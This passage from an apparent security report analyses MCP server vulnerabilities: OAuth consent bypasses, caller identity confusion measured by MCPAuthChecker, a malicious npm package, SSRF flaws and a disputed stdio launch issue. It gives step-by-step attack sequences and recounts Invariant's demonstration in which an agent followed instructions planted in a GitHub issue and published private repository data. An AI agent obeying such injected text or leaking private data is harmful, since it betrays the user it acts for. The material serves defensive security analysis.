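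Obsidian found the same weakness at an unnamed company, where two other decisions made the attack easier. The service behind the MCP server treated the server as a trusted client and did not require users' consent, so a logged-in victim only had to click a link. The MCP server also used token passthrough, meaning that it gave out the service's own access token. This token contained the user's name and access key, so an attacker could use it to call the service directly.

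### Consent for one client that benefits another

Many companies let an MCP server act as a proxy because their existing authorization servers do not support DCR. Obsidian tested 660 authorization servers and found that only 27 (4%) supported it. A company that wants to accept unknown MCP clients therefore often gives its MCP server a small authorization server of its own. Clients register there, and the MCP server uses one fixed client ID for all of them at the company's existing authorization server.

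This arrangement is open to the confused-deputy attack that Model Context Protocol describes, in which a user's earlier approval of the fixed ID also lets in an attacker's client. The attack is possible because the MCP server does not ask the user to approve each client separately.

#### An attacker who gives the consent

The payment company Square had such a consent page on its MCP server, and Obsidian still found a way around it. A merchant who had connected an assistant to Square could lose control of the account in these steps:

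1. The merchant connects an honest client and approves it. Square's authorization server remembers the approval under the MCP server's fixed client ID.
2. The attacker registers another client at the MCP server, with a return address on the attacker's website, and starts a login.
3. The MCP server asks for consent, and the attacker gives it in their own browser.
4. The MCP server sends the attacker's browser on to Square's authorization server. The attacker copies this link and sends it to the merchant.
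5. The merchant clicks the link. Square's authorization server recognises the fixed client ID and skips its consent page.
6. The MCP server receives Square's reply and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can read the merchant's transactions and bank account details through the MCP server.

The MCP server had obtained consent for the attacker's client from the attacker, not the merchant. It did not check that the login finished in the same browser where the client was approved. A server can check this by setting a cookie when the user approves, linking it to the `state` value, and comparing the two when the reply arrives. In the attack on Square, the merchant's browser would have had no matching cookie, so the check would have failed.

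The Model Context Protocol now requires this comparison and forbids the server from setting the cookie before the user approves. It also requires the consent page to name the client, the permissions and the return address.

An attacker can defeat the comparison by planting their own cookie in the victim's browser, which may be possible if they control any subdomain of the company's website. Obsidian demonstrated this on the MCP server of the website builder Wix by pointing a Wix subdomain at its own machine in a local test. The cookie was open to this attack, but Obsidian did not show that an outsider could have taken over a subdomain. Browsers reject such planted cookies if the cookie's name starts with `__Host-`, a prefix that the Model Context Protocol requires.

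#### Incomplete fixes and shared libraries

Someone had reported the flaw to Square before Obsidian did, and Square had then restricted return addresses at registration. The restriction applied only to new clients, so a client an attacker had registered earlier still worked. Obsidian reported its findings to several companies in July and August 2025, and they fixed the flaws in late September. MCP's maintainers added guidance on these attacks on 25 November.

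Developers who use a library for login can inherit the flaw from it. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, has had the flaw more than once. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes a case from October 2025. It arose with login providers such as Microsoft's Entra ID, which does not support DCR, so FastMCP acts as the authorization server itself.

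In March 2026, four months after the new guidance, vuln.today's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) reported another such flaw, this time in FastMCP's proxy for GitHub logins. Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes almost the same sequence as at Square. The attacker consents, copies the GitHub link and sends it to someone who has already connected to the server. GitHub skips the consent page for clients the user has already approved, and FastMCP's proxy did not check that consent had just been given in the victim's browser.

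The Fudan-led study does not count the servers open to this attack, because missing consent for each client is not among its nine flaws. All 119 servers met one condition for the attack by offering DCR, and the 81 with a second login typically met another by using a fixed client ID for it. The attack also requires a service that remembers consent and an MCP server that fails to obtain or check the user's consent for each client itself.

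### Severity and the nine CVEs

The researchers notified the affected companies of the confirmed flaws that had practical security impact, and several companies acknowledged them. Nine of the flaws received CVE IDs, which identify vulnerabilities in public databases. Seven of these IDs are for malicious registration, including CVE-2026-26390 for the error-monitoring server.

Another flaw, CVE-2025-69898, affected a server that lets AI tools edit documents and projects. Its authorization server accepted unregistered redirect URIs and did not require PKCE. An attacker could change the redirect URI in a login link, remove the PKCE challenge, and redeem the resulting authorization code without a verifier.

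Requiring PKCE would not have stopped this attack, although the researchers say its absence made the open redirect worse. The attacker writes the login link, so they could have inserted their own challenge and kept the verifier. Comparing the return address with the registered one would have stopped the attack. PKCE helps when the victim's own client starts the login and someone else intercepts the code.

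A PKCE downgrade is therefore usually a weaker flaw by itself. A client that always sends a hashed challenge can still be protected at a server that merely tolerates requests without one. Some of the other flaws also need further help before they harm anyone:

- An attacker can replay a code only after obtaining it.
- If PKCE is missing on the second connection, the MCP server may still have to prove its identity with a secret when it redeems a code.
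- Of the 28 servers with an open redirect, 15 accepted an attacker's domain outright. The other 13 accepted lesser variations, such as an internet address in an unusual notation or a path that did not exist.

Public databases rate comparable flaws on a ten-point scale, and the scores reflect what the attacker can obtain. The table includes an early case, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), in which Cloudflare's OAuth library for MCP servers did not check that the return address was allowed for the client.

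| Software | What the attacker can obtain | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| FastMCP, GitHub proxy | Access to the MCP server as the victim | 8.2, High |
| Coroot | The authorization code of a signed-in user | 7.0, High |
| Cloudflare's OAuth library | The victim's credentials, if the victim has used such a server before and visits a malicious website | 6.0, Medium |
| n8n | A visit to the attacker's website | 4.7, Medium |

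Each of these attacks requires the victim to click a link or visit a website. They are unrelated to tool poisoning because the MCP server is not malicious, the language model is not involved, and the attacker can call the server's tools without going through the victim's agent.

### Which flaws the July 2026 rules address

Most of the nine flaws broke rules that already existed. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that earlier specifications had already established the core of MCP's authorization and that the July revision mainly clarifies how to apply it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires authorization servers to compare return addresses exactly, which rules out an open redirect. The consent page bypass breaks the rule that these servers must show the return address's host name, which appears in a passage on Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD).

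The new rules do little against malicious registration. The issuer check runs in the client, and in this attack the client belongs to the attacker. A client that uses DCR must now declare whether it is a web application or an installed one, so that the authorization server can apply suitable checks, but the attacker can truthfully declare a web application and register a website.

The deprecation of DCR should help more, but slowly, since only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers Obsidian examined supported its replacement, CIMD. The Fudan-led study also recommends moving to CIMD, but describes it as optional in MCP, although the maintainers had already made it a recommendation in November 2025.

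CIMD also solves only part of the problem, because an attacker can publish a metadata document on their own domain and list their own return address in it. The operator can then block the domain, and the user may notice it on the consent page, but a server that accepts every domain and hides the return address would still send the attacker the code.

Model Context Protocol notes that the proxy-consent attack also still works against proxies that support DCR, and requires them to obtain consent for each "dynamically registered client". Read literally, this requirement does not cover a client that identifies itself through CIMD, but a proxy that accepts such clients from any domain needs the same consent page. Obsidian hopes companies will adopt CIMD in their main authorization servers, which would make the proxies unnecessary.

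### Measurements since May 2026

In the closest later measurement, *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for public MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640, and tested 414 of them for a wide range of vulnerabilities. 380 of the tested servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

That doesn't mean logins became rarer after the census, because Padilla excluded servers that answered his first contact with an authentication error, which is how a properly protected server should respond. His sample leaves out many of the servers with a working login. The 380 also include servers that use static tokens or keys, so the comparable share in the census is 69.55%, not the 40.55% without any authentication. Anyone could call the tools of 106 of 464 servers (23%) in the one scan for which Padilla reports this number. He did not repeat the tests for the nine OAuth flaws, so his study can't show whether developers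 have fixed them.

Researchers would have to retest the same servers to find out whether logins have improved, because a new census would partly cover different ones. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without a security review, but the disappearances alone don't establish that, since many of these servers run on shared hosting platforms where people put up short-lived projects.

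## Servers that do not distinguish their callers

The login flaws in remote servers let an attacker obtain a token in a user's name. Against some servers, an attacker doesn't need to obtain one. Once a user has authorized such a server, it keeps that authority and applies it to every later tool call without checking who is calling. Even agents the user knows nothing about can use it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

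In this threat model, the attacker controls an agent that can remotely send `tools/call` messages to the server, but does not control the server's process or see the user's credentials. The server becomes a confused deputy, much as the agent did in the WhatsApp attack, but here the attacker doesn't have to deceive a language model.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the model's position between the user and the server. In ordinary business software, the application passes the user's identity along with each request. A model may not retain that identity, and a server can't rely on the model to forward it. Developers therefore have the user log in to the server directly, and they store the login result for later calls.

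That may explain how developers fell into the habit, but it is a weak justification for doing the same on a remote server. Under MCP's authorization rules, the client attaches an access token to every request, so the caller's identity can reach the server without passing through the model. Huang and colleagues do not blame the specification either. They write that it lets servers reuse an authorization and leaves developers to decide whose calls the authorization covers.

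### One server and two agents

Suppose Mira's team runs an MCP server for its chat system on the office network, and her assistant uses it. A contractor's agent on the same network can reach the server, but nobody has given the agent access to the team's messages. The agent sends a `tools/call` request for `read_channel`, naming the channel where the team discusses customers.

If the server does not check who is calling, it runs the function that matches the tool's name. The function fetches the messages with a key the server loaded at startup, and the contractor's agent receives them. This would work even if Mira had never used the server.

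If the server caches authority, the contractor's call works only after Mira has logged in. Her login leaves a chat token in the server's memory. When the contractor's call arrives, the server checks whether it holds a valid token, finds hers and uses it. The chat system logs the request as Mira's.

A server that binds authority to the caller requires an access token with every call, so it refuses the contractor's agent if the agent has none. If the agent has a valid token from the contractor's login, the server looks for a chat credential that belongs to the contractor, finds none and refuses the call. This lookup is essential because a server that accepted any valid token and then used Mira's stored credential would still fail to distinguish its callers.

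Many servers fall between these patterns. Huang and colleagues use the label AuthRuntime for tools that check authorization when they run, but rely on information in memory or check only part of what they should. For example, a chat server might check the caller before sending a message but not before reading one. AuthRuntime is hard to separate from cached authority, since both can depend on what an earlier caller left in memory.

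### How MCPAuthChecker examines a server

The researchers built MCPAuthChecker to look for these patterns in thousands of projects. It analyses a server's source code and runs some of the server's tools. It works in three phases.

1. It finds where a tool call becomes an action. MCP has no fixed function in which every tool starts, and developers register tools in many ways. MCPAuthChecker uses CodeQL, a system for querying source code like a database, to trace how values move through the program. It then searches for seven common styles of registration and records the function behind each tool.
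2. It follows the paths from each tool to sensitive operations. Starting at the tool's function, it lists every function that this one can call, directly or through others. Along each path it looks for authorization checks and records whether they happen at startup or at each call, and whether they depend on the caller. It also looks for operations that run system commands, touch files, use the network or control a device.
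3. It tests selected tools by running them. This phase covers tools whose code contains authorization logic that the analysis can't settle. MCPAuthChecker starts the server behind a proxy, sends test calls and watches the results. If a call reaches the resource without a login prompt or an authorization error, the program concludes that the existing authorization was enough.

One of the servers in the study, `git-mcp`, has a tool that runs Git commands. The tool passes its arguments to a helper function, which starts Git with the server's privileges. The code checks neither the caller nor the arguments.

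As Huang and colleagues describe it, the third phase looks for calls that succeed after authorization, and they don't mention a second caller with a different identity. The test may therefore confuse a server that ignores identity with one that correctly recognises a returning caller, since both would answer without a new prompt. It could also miss vulnerable servers. The team used no real credentials, so a server that needs a working key for a commercial service might reject a test call for that reason alone, and the program could mistake the rejection for a proper check.

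#### Measured accuracy

The researchers checked the tool extraction by hand on 100 randomly chosen projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. They also report the accuracy of the two steps that build on the extraction.

| Step | Found, Python | False positives, Python | Found, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tools | 94.1% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
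| Detecting authorization | 92.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% | 4.8% |
| Detecting sensitive operations | 94.0% | 9.0% | 96.0% | 8.0% |

The Python figures for finding tools don't quite agree. MCPAuthChecker listed 338 tools and found 94.1% of the 321 real ones, or 302. That leaves 36 false positives, or 10.7% of the list.

Misses in the second row matter most, because when MCPAuthChecker misses a real check, as it does in nearly one case in ten, it can label a safe tool as unprotected. The table gives separate rates for each step, but Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy for the final conclusion that a server is vulnerable. That accuracy can't be calculated from the separate rates, because errors in different steps may add up or cancel out.

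### Results for 6,137 servers

The team collected 6,137 open-source server projects from two existing datasets and judged 2,846 of them (46.4%) vulnerable. The published breakdown lists another 2,554 as secure. The remaining 737 appear in neither group, so vulnerable servers make up 52.7% of the 5,400 with a verdict.

A server can have several tools with different faults, so the categories below overlap. The percentages are shares of the servers with a verdict.

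| Type of server | Vulnerable | No check | Cached authority | Incomplete check at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics and monitoring | 62.2% | 18.9% | 7.8% | 44.4% |
| Security and testing | 59.7% | 26.9% | 9.2% | 34.5% |
| Web scraping and search | 55.0% | 29.4% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Data science and AI | 54.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 32.1% |
| API and integration | 54.7% | 18.3% | 4.2% | 39.0% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 53.4% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 37.2% |
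| Developer tools | 52.0% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 28.2% |
| Databases and storage | 46.9% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 38.3% |
| Cloud and infrastructure | 45.7% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 31.4% |
| Other | 56.0% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

Huang and colleagues write that insecure tools dominate in every category, but secure servers are the majority in databases and cloud infrastructure. Tools without any check are most common in web scraping and search and least common in databases. Some of the servers in the "no check" column may not need a check, because MCPAuthChecker counts network requests as sensitive operations, and a tool that searches public web pages may have nothing to protect.

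That column also fits the definition of caller identity confusion poorly, because a server that never authorized anyone has no earlier authorization to reuse. Across all types, 1,279 servers had tools with no check, 242 had cached authority and 1,639 had incomplete runtime checks. Because a server can have both of the last two faults, the number with at least one of them is between 1,639 and 1,881. Caller identity confusion in the strict sense therefore affects 27% to 31% of the 6,137 servers. For the rest of the 46.4%, a missing check is the only fault.

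Popular projects were vulnerable too. The researchers grouped the servers by how many stars GitHub users had given them. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

| GitHub stars | Servers with a verdict | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 4,626 | 2,401 | 51.9% |
| 50–100 | 316 | 192 | 60.8% |
| 100–500 | 334 | 181 | 54.2% |
| 500–1,000 | 58 | 29 | 50.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 66 | 43 | 65.2% |

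The most popular group has the highest rate, but it contains 66 servers, so the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval about 53% to 76%). Popular servers may also offer more tools, which would give them more chances for a fault.

The study also finds that a few developers wrote a disproportionate number of the vulnerable servers. The three most prolific developers have the highest counts because they publish so many servers. Only about a third of their servers are vulnerable, which is below the overall rate.

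#### Named cases and disclosures

Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of attack on specific projects. In `git-mcp`, a caller could run arbitrary commands on the machine, because Git can be configured to start other programs. Two other projects let any caller control a browser or the computer's mouse and keyboard, so an attacker could click through a confirmation dialog meant for a human. Servers for the chat service Slack and for Amazon's cloud-cost data log in once with a powerful credential and use it for every call. Slack would receive an attacker's requests as valid requests from a known account and couldn't distinguish them from legitimate ones.

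The researchers state that their findings come from examining code, and that they carried out no unauthorized operations and touched no deployed system. They confirmed that the code lacks the checks but did not show an outsider taking over a server in use, although they present these as real-world attacks.

The researchers began reporting the flaws privately to maintainers in January. They reported only some of them at first and planned further rounds, because there were too many affected projects to contact at once. They don't give the number of reports or the maintainers' replies, so outsiders can't tell how many developers accept that their servers are flawed.

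### Who else can reach the server

Code analysis can show that a server would carry out a second caller's requests, but whether there is a second caller depends on the deployment. The breakdowns by category, popularity and author don't separate local servers from remote ones.

The contractor's agent can't send a message from another computer into the private channel between a host and its local stdio server. If the agent launched the same software itself, it would get a separate copy without Mira's credentials. MCPAuthChecker's proxy gives every server the same interface for calls, so the tests show what happens once a call arrives, even for servers that outsiders normally can't call.

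Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is based on this private channel. A client that starts a stdio server already has full control over the server's process, so the official development kits don't try to protect one from the other. A local server that reads Mira's key from its environment at startup and uses it for every call follows Model Context Protocol's recommendation for stdio, but it also seems to meet the study's definition of cached authority. Calling such a server "vulnerable" means that its design would be dangerous in other settings.

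| Deployment | Who can make the second call | What the missing check adds |
|---|---|---|
| stdio server, one assistant | Only that assistant | Usually nothing |
| stdio server, several agents in one host | Another agent in the same host | One agent can use authority that the user meant for another |
| HTTP server on the user's own machine | Any program that can connect to it | The program gains the accounts that the server has opened |
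| Remote server for one user | Anyone who can reach its address | A stranger can act as that user |
| Remote server for many users | Every user, and perhaps strangers | One user can act as another |

In the second row, binding authority to the client wouldn't help, because both agents use the same client and the server treats them as one caller. The host has to keep the agents separate. The case in the third row resembles the WhatsApp bridge published by verygoodplugins, which accepted requests from any program on the machine.

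Developers sometimes put a local stdio server behind a network bridge so that colleagues can share it, and a check that was unnecessary on one person's laptop then becomes essential. Similarly, under the maintainers' policy, a flaw in the development kits that is out of scope over stdio counts as a vulnerability if someone can reach the same code through a remote transport. Anyone who runs a stdio server with fewer privileges than its client must enforce that privilege boundary separately.

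The 46.4% is therefore an estimate of the share of open-source projects that contain the pattern, not the share of servers that an attacker could exploit today. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a census of live servers that outsiders can reach, but it doesn't inspect their code. Combining the two studies would require matching live servers to the flawed projects they run.

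### Static keys in Astrix's survey

A second caller's access depends on the credential the server holds. Astrix, which sells products for managing the credentials that software uses, surveyed open-source MCP servers and published the results on 15 October 2025 in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). The survey found that 88% of the servers need credentials. Static API keys and personal access tokens are used by 53%, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read the key from an environment variable.

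Static keys make caller identity confusion worse because they are often long-lived and often grant more access than a task needs. If the chat server in the example held a short-lived token with permission to read one channel, the contractor's agent would gain much less. But a server that uses a static key doesn't necessarily confuse its callers. Mira's customer-database server uses a single service key and still checks each caller's access token. Astrix's 53% can't be added to the 46.4% because one figure describes connections into the server and the other describes connections out of it.

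Skverer's evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Astrix had a language model classify the README files, the introductory documents of software projects, from 5,205 GitHub repositories, but did not analyse the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The sample also favours projects with many stars, because GitHub returns only 1,000 results per search and Astrix sorted the results by popularity.

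The model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers. Among the rest, about 86% used static credentials and about 14% used OAuth. The exact shares are uncertain, but OAuth would be in the minority even if all the unidentified servers used it. Skverer says the model was also poor at recognising how servers store credentials, so the 79% figure is less certain.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that some services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so developers have to ask the user for an API key. The surveyed servers' wide use of environment variables, the usual source of credentials for a stdio server, suggests that many of them run locally.

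Alongside the survey, Astrix released a free tool that fetches a key from a secure store and passes it to the server at startup. The key no longer sits in a configuration file where another program could read it. Skverer acknowledges that this does not narrow the key's permissions or shorten its life. The tool also does not fix caller identity confusion, because the server still uses the same key for every caller.

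### Tying each call to its caller

Huang and colleagues recommend that servers bind authority when a connection opens. In their design, the client's `initialize` message creates a session that ties together the access token, the client's ID and the connection. The server runs later calls only within their own session, so the contractor's agent couldn't use the session of Mira's assistant.

Their sample code reads a token and the expected client ID from a file on the server, then compares that ID with the name the client gives when it connects. Unless the server also verifies that name, the contractor's agent could give the name of Mira's assistant and receive a session with her token.

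The design also relies on the `initialize` message and protocol sessions, which Model Context Protocol removed in the July 2026 revision. A server that follows this revision has to identify the caller again for each request. It can do this by checking the access token and using only credentials stored for the user and client named there. Relying on cached authority is therefore harder to justify for a remote server than it was before. Servers that still support older revisions can use sessions, provided they verify who opened each one.

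Operators can limit the damage without changing the server's code. If they run `git-mcp` in a container with access to only one project folder, a stranger who reaches the server can't read the rest of the disk. Huang and colleagues consider such limits useful but coarse, because the container allows Mira's assistant and the contractor's agent to take the same actions.

Binding each call to its caller protects Mira from other people's agents, but a poisoned tool description can still misdirect her own assistant. The MCP server may also not pass the caller's identity onward, a problem that some proposals try to fix.

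## Incidents and disputed flaws in deployed tool servers

The code survey found thousands of servers that might act for the wrong caller, but did not show anyone exploiting one. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 involve software that people were using. Two, Asana and postmark-mcp, are incidents. The others are a researchers' demonstration, a flaw that Google and reportedly four other organisations fixed, and a dispute over whether a flaw exists.

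| Case | Access used | Boundary that failed | Confirmed harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, May 2025 (demonstration) | The user's own GitHub account | Between strangers' text and private code | None outside a test account | Invariant advised users to narrow the agent's access |
| Asana, May–June 2025 (incident) | Ordinary logins by users at other companies | Between one customer's data and another's | Possible exposure, with no sign that anyone viewed the data | Asana corrected the code and reset all connections |
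| postmark-mcp, September 2025 (incident) | The user's own Postmark account | Between a package's publisher and its users' mail | Theft of outgoing mail, on an unknown scale | The developer deleted the package, but installed copies still work |
| Request forgery, 2026 (flaw) | The server's position inside a network | Between the internet and internal machines | None recorded for Google's software | Google added checks on addresses |
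| stdio launch, April 2026 (disputed) | The system account that runs the application | Between a service's customers and its machines | Researchers ran commands on six live services | Several projects issued patches, and Anthropic revised its guidance |

### A public bug report that reached private code

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories and offers an MCP server that lets an agent work with them. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, this server acts through the user's account, so the agent can reach the user's private repositories too.

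Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a stranger could take advantage of this:

1. The attacker opens an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in the user's public repository. The issue contains instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues there.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue, follows the instructions and fetches information from the private repositories.
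4. The agent puts that information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone can now read it.

Invariant tried this with Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, a recent model at the time, on a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private projects. The agent published the name of a private project, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant does not report how often the attack worked, and no real user lost data.

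GitHub's permission checks allowed every request because each came from the repositories' owner. The tools were not malicious, so this was the better-known form of prompt injection, like the WhatsApp experiment in which the attacker only sent a message. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, and a request to read a private repository should look odd to someone who asked about public issues. But Invariant points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

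Invariant calls this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub MCP server, but also explains that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone with a server patch. The second description is more accurate, because the attack needs an agent that can read strangers' text, read private data and write where strangers can see it, all in one session. Removing any of these abilities would stop the attack. For example, with a token limited to the public repository, the agent would have had no private code to leak.

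Invariant also recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, but considers token permissions too rigid for everyday work. It proposes a rule, enforced by its own product, that blocks an agent from using two repositories in the same session. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories and wouldn't help when the hostile text and the secrets are in the same repository.

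### Asana's exposure of data between customers

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 as an opt-in feature. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one company's data to users at another.

In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers on 16 June that a bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of its MCP server. UpGuard thinks the bug was there from the first release, so the exposure probably lasted about five weeks.

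An Asana user could log in normally and receive another company's data, without anyone stealing a credential or deceiving a model. Tenant isolation, which separates customers who share the same software, had failed. Asana wrote that the exposure was limited to projects, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions. This presumably means the user whose data leaked, since the recipient had no permissions at the other company.

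The published accounts do not give a technical cause. The symptom fits a server that confuses its callers, but a faulty database query or a cache shared between customers could produce the same result.

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana told BleepingComputer the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers. That is less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. The 1,000 may be the number of customers that had used the feature, because Asana notified every customer with at least one MCP user.

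TechRadar also writes that the platform was leaking data for a month, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Asana reported no attack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. However, Asana asked customers to review the data they had received through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently couldn't rule out that some data had reached the wrong company. Some recipients may not have noticed, because an assistant can include another company's task in a summary without showing where it came from.

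Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. Its status notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), lists the interruption from 5 to 17 June as maintenance, so customers did not learn the reason until 12 days after the discovery. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. They could request logs and a list of the users whose data others might have read.

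### The package that copied outgoing mail

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. Its official MCP server, whose code it publishes on GitHub, lets agents send mail through a customer's Postmark account. Someone else copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public index of JavaScript packages. Postmark confirmed that it had no part in the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

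The security company Koi discovered that the postmark-mcp package was malicious. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address on a domain that seems to belong to another of the developer's projects. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Koi calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

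The package used the access its users had given it. Postmark received a valid request from a customer's account to send a message to two people, and sent it. Postmark says its own service remained secure.

In this case, the model wrote an ordinary call with the right recipient, and the server's code then added a second one. Koi writes that an assistant will follow a tool's instruction to copy everything to a stranger's address, but this model received no such instruction. An approval dialog would have shown only the intended recipient. A check for altered tool descriptions would have missed the change, and a model that resists every poisoned description would have made the same call.

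Limiting the server's network access would not have helped either, because the server needed to contact only Postmark, which then delivered the copies. This left evidence in the mail logs, which Koi advises users to search for the extra recipient.

Koi's criticism that MCP has no security model is only partly fair, because the same line of code in an ordinary email library would have let an attacker steal the same messages. Koi complains more specifically that developers install MCP servers outside their company's inventories and vendor reviews, so the security team may not know that a package like this is in use.

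#### How much mail was stolen

Koi estimated the scale of the theft from the package's 1,500 weekly downloads. It assumed that 20% were in active use, that each of these represented an organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 300 × 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi describes these figures as guesses, and the weekly download count behind them is also doubtful. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 total downloads before the package was removed. If both numbers are right, nearly all the downloads happened in a single week. The total may include downloads of the harmless versions, and one organisation or automated scanner can download a package many times. Neither Koi nor Postmark identifies a victim.

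The theft is well established. Version 1.0.16 sent a copy of users' outgoing mail to the hidden address, and Postmark describes the package as stealing users' emails. The messages could have included password resets, invoices and internal documents.

The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept working. Users had to remove the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

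### Fetching an address that only the server can reach

Some MCP servers fetch web pages or call other services for an agent. Suppose Mira's employer runs such a server inside the company network. A firewall keeps outsiders away from the company's internal wiki, but the MCP server is on the same side of the firewall as the wiki. An attacker could use it as follows:

1. The attacker writes instructions in a bug report or on a web page that Mira's assistant will read.
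2. The assistant follows them and asks the server to fetch an address belonging to the internal wiki.
3. The server sends the request. The wiki answers because the request comes from inside the network.
4. The server returns the page to the assistant as an ordinary tool result.

This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), the same kind of attack that threatens an authorization server when it fetches a client's metadata document. To obtain the wiki page, the attacker still has to make the assistant send it somewhere. An attacker who can call the server directly doesn't need that step. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* stresses that an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, not only AI assistants.

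The attack exploits the server's position in the network and sometimes also exposes a credential. Many cloud machines can query an internal metadata service for information about themselves, which may include keys to the owner's cloud account. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) lists this service as a target, along with internal network services and programs that accept connections only from their own machine.

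A server can't prevent the attack just by comparing the requested address with a list of forbidden ones. The attacker can supply a permitted address that redirects to a forbidden one, or use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless public address when the server checks it and to an internal address when the server connects. Syed therefore recommends checking the IP address at the moment of connection and repeating the check for every redirect. The operator should also restrict the server's outgoing connections at the operating system or container level, in case the program's own checks fail.

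#### Google's flaw and four other reports

The best-documented case is CVE-2026-14540, a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) reproduces Google's record of it. A caller could supply part of the path for the toolbox's request to another service. A crafted path could make that service return a redirect, which the toolbox followed to any internal or external address without checking.

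NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) shows a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, which Google itself assigned. When MITRE published the record on 31 July 2026, neither Google nor the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed any reports of exploitation. Google's fix checks numerical addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges and guards against DNS rebinding.

The record credits Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also wrote the recommendations published under the name Syed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, relays his account of four more fixes:

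- **JPMorgan Chase.** A server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity and says the bank confirmed and fixed it.
- **Weaviate.** This company restricted the addresses in its Google module to Google's own services.
- **DINUM.** The French government's digital directorate runs a server for the national open-data platform, which also fetched addresses that it received from outside.
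- **Tangerang.** The city government in Indonesia fixed a flaw of the same type.

Google's record independently confirms the first of the five cases. Mohiuddin's own account is the only evidence for the other four. He also says that findings remain unresolved in five US federal government MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. He considers the five fixes proof of this. They support him to some extent, especially the JPMorgan case. The bank's server derived from an Amazon project that never fetched callers' addresses, so the bank's developers had not inherited the flaw.

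But Syed was looking for this flaw, and his five positive findings don't show how common it is without the number of servers he tested and found safe. SSRF is an old problem in web software, but agents add a new way to exploit it. A developer may assume that a tool's arguments come from a trusted assistant, although a stranger's text can determine what the assistant writes. Syed therefore advises that servers treat all arguments as untrusted.

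The right fix depends on what the server is for. Weaviate's module only needs to contact Google, so a short list of permitted hosts is enough. A general tool for fetching web pages can't use such a list, so it has to block internal addresses. Syed cites public reports of SSRF in a page-fetching server from MCP's own collection and in Microsoft's server for controlling a browser. The browser case can be worse, because the browser may already be logged in to the user's accounts.

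### The dispute over launching local servers

An MCP client launches a local stdio server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a critical, systemic vulnerability, because whoever supplies the configuration can run any command on the machine.

OX, a software-security company, began its investigation with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add a custom MCP server by entering its launch command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX entered other commands instead, and the machine running GPT Researcher executed them. OX traced the behaviour through LangChain's MCP adapter to Anthropic's official development kits, which pass the configured command to the operating system.

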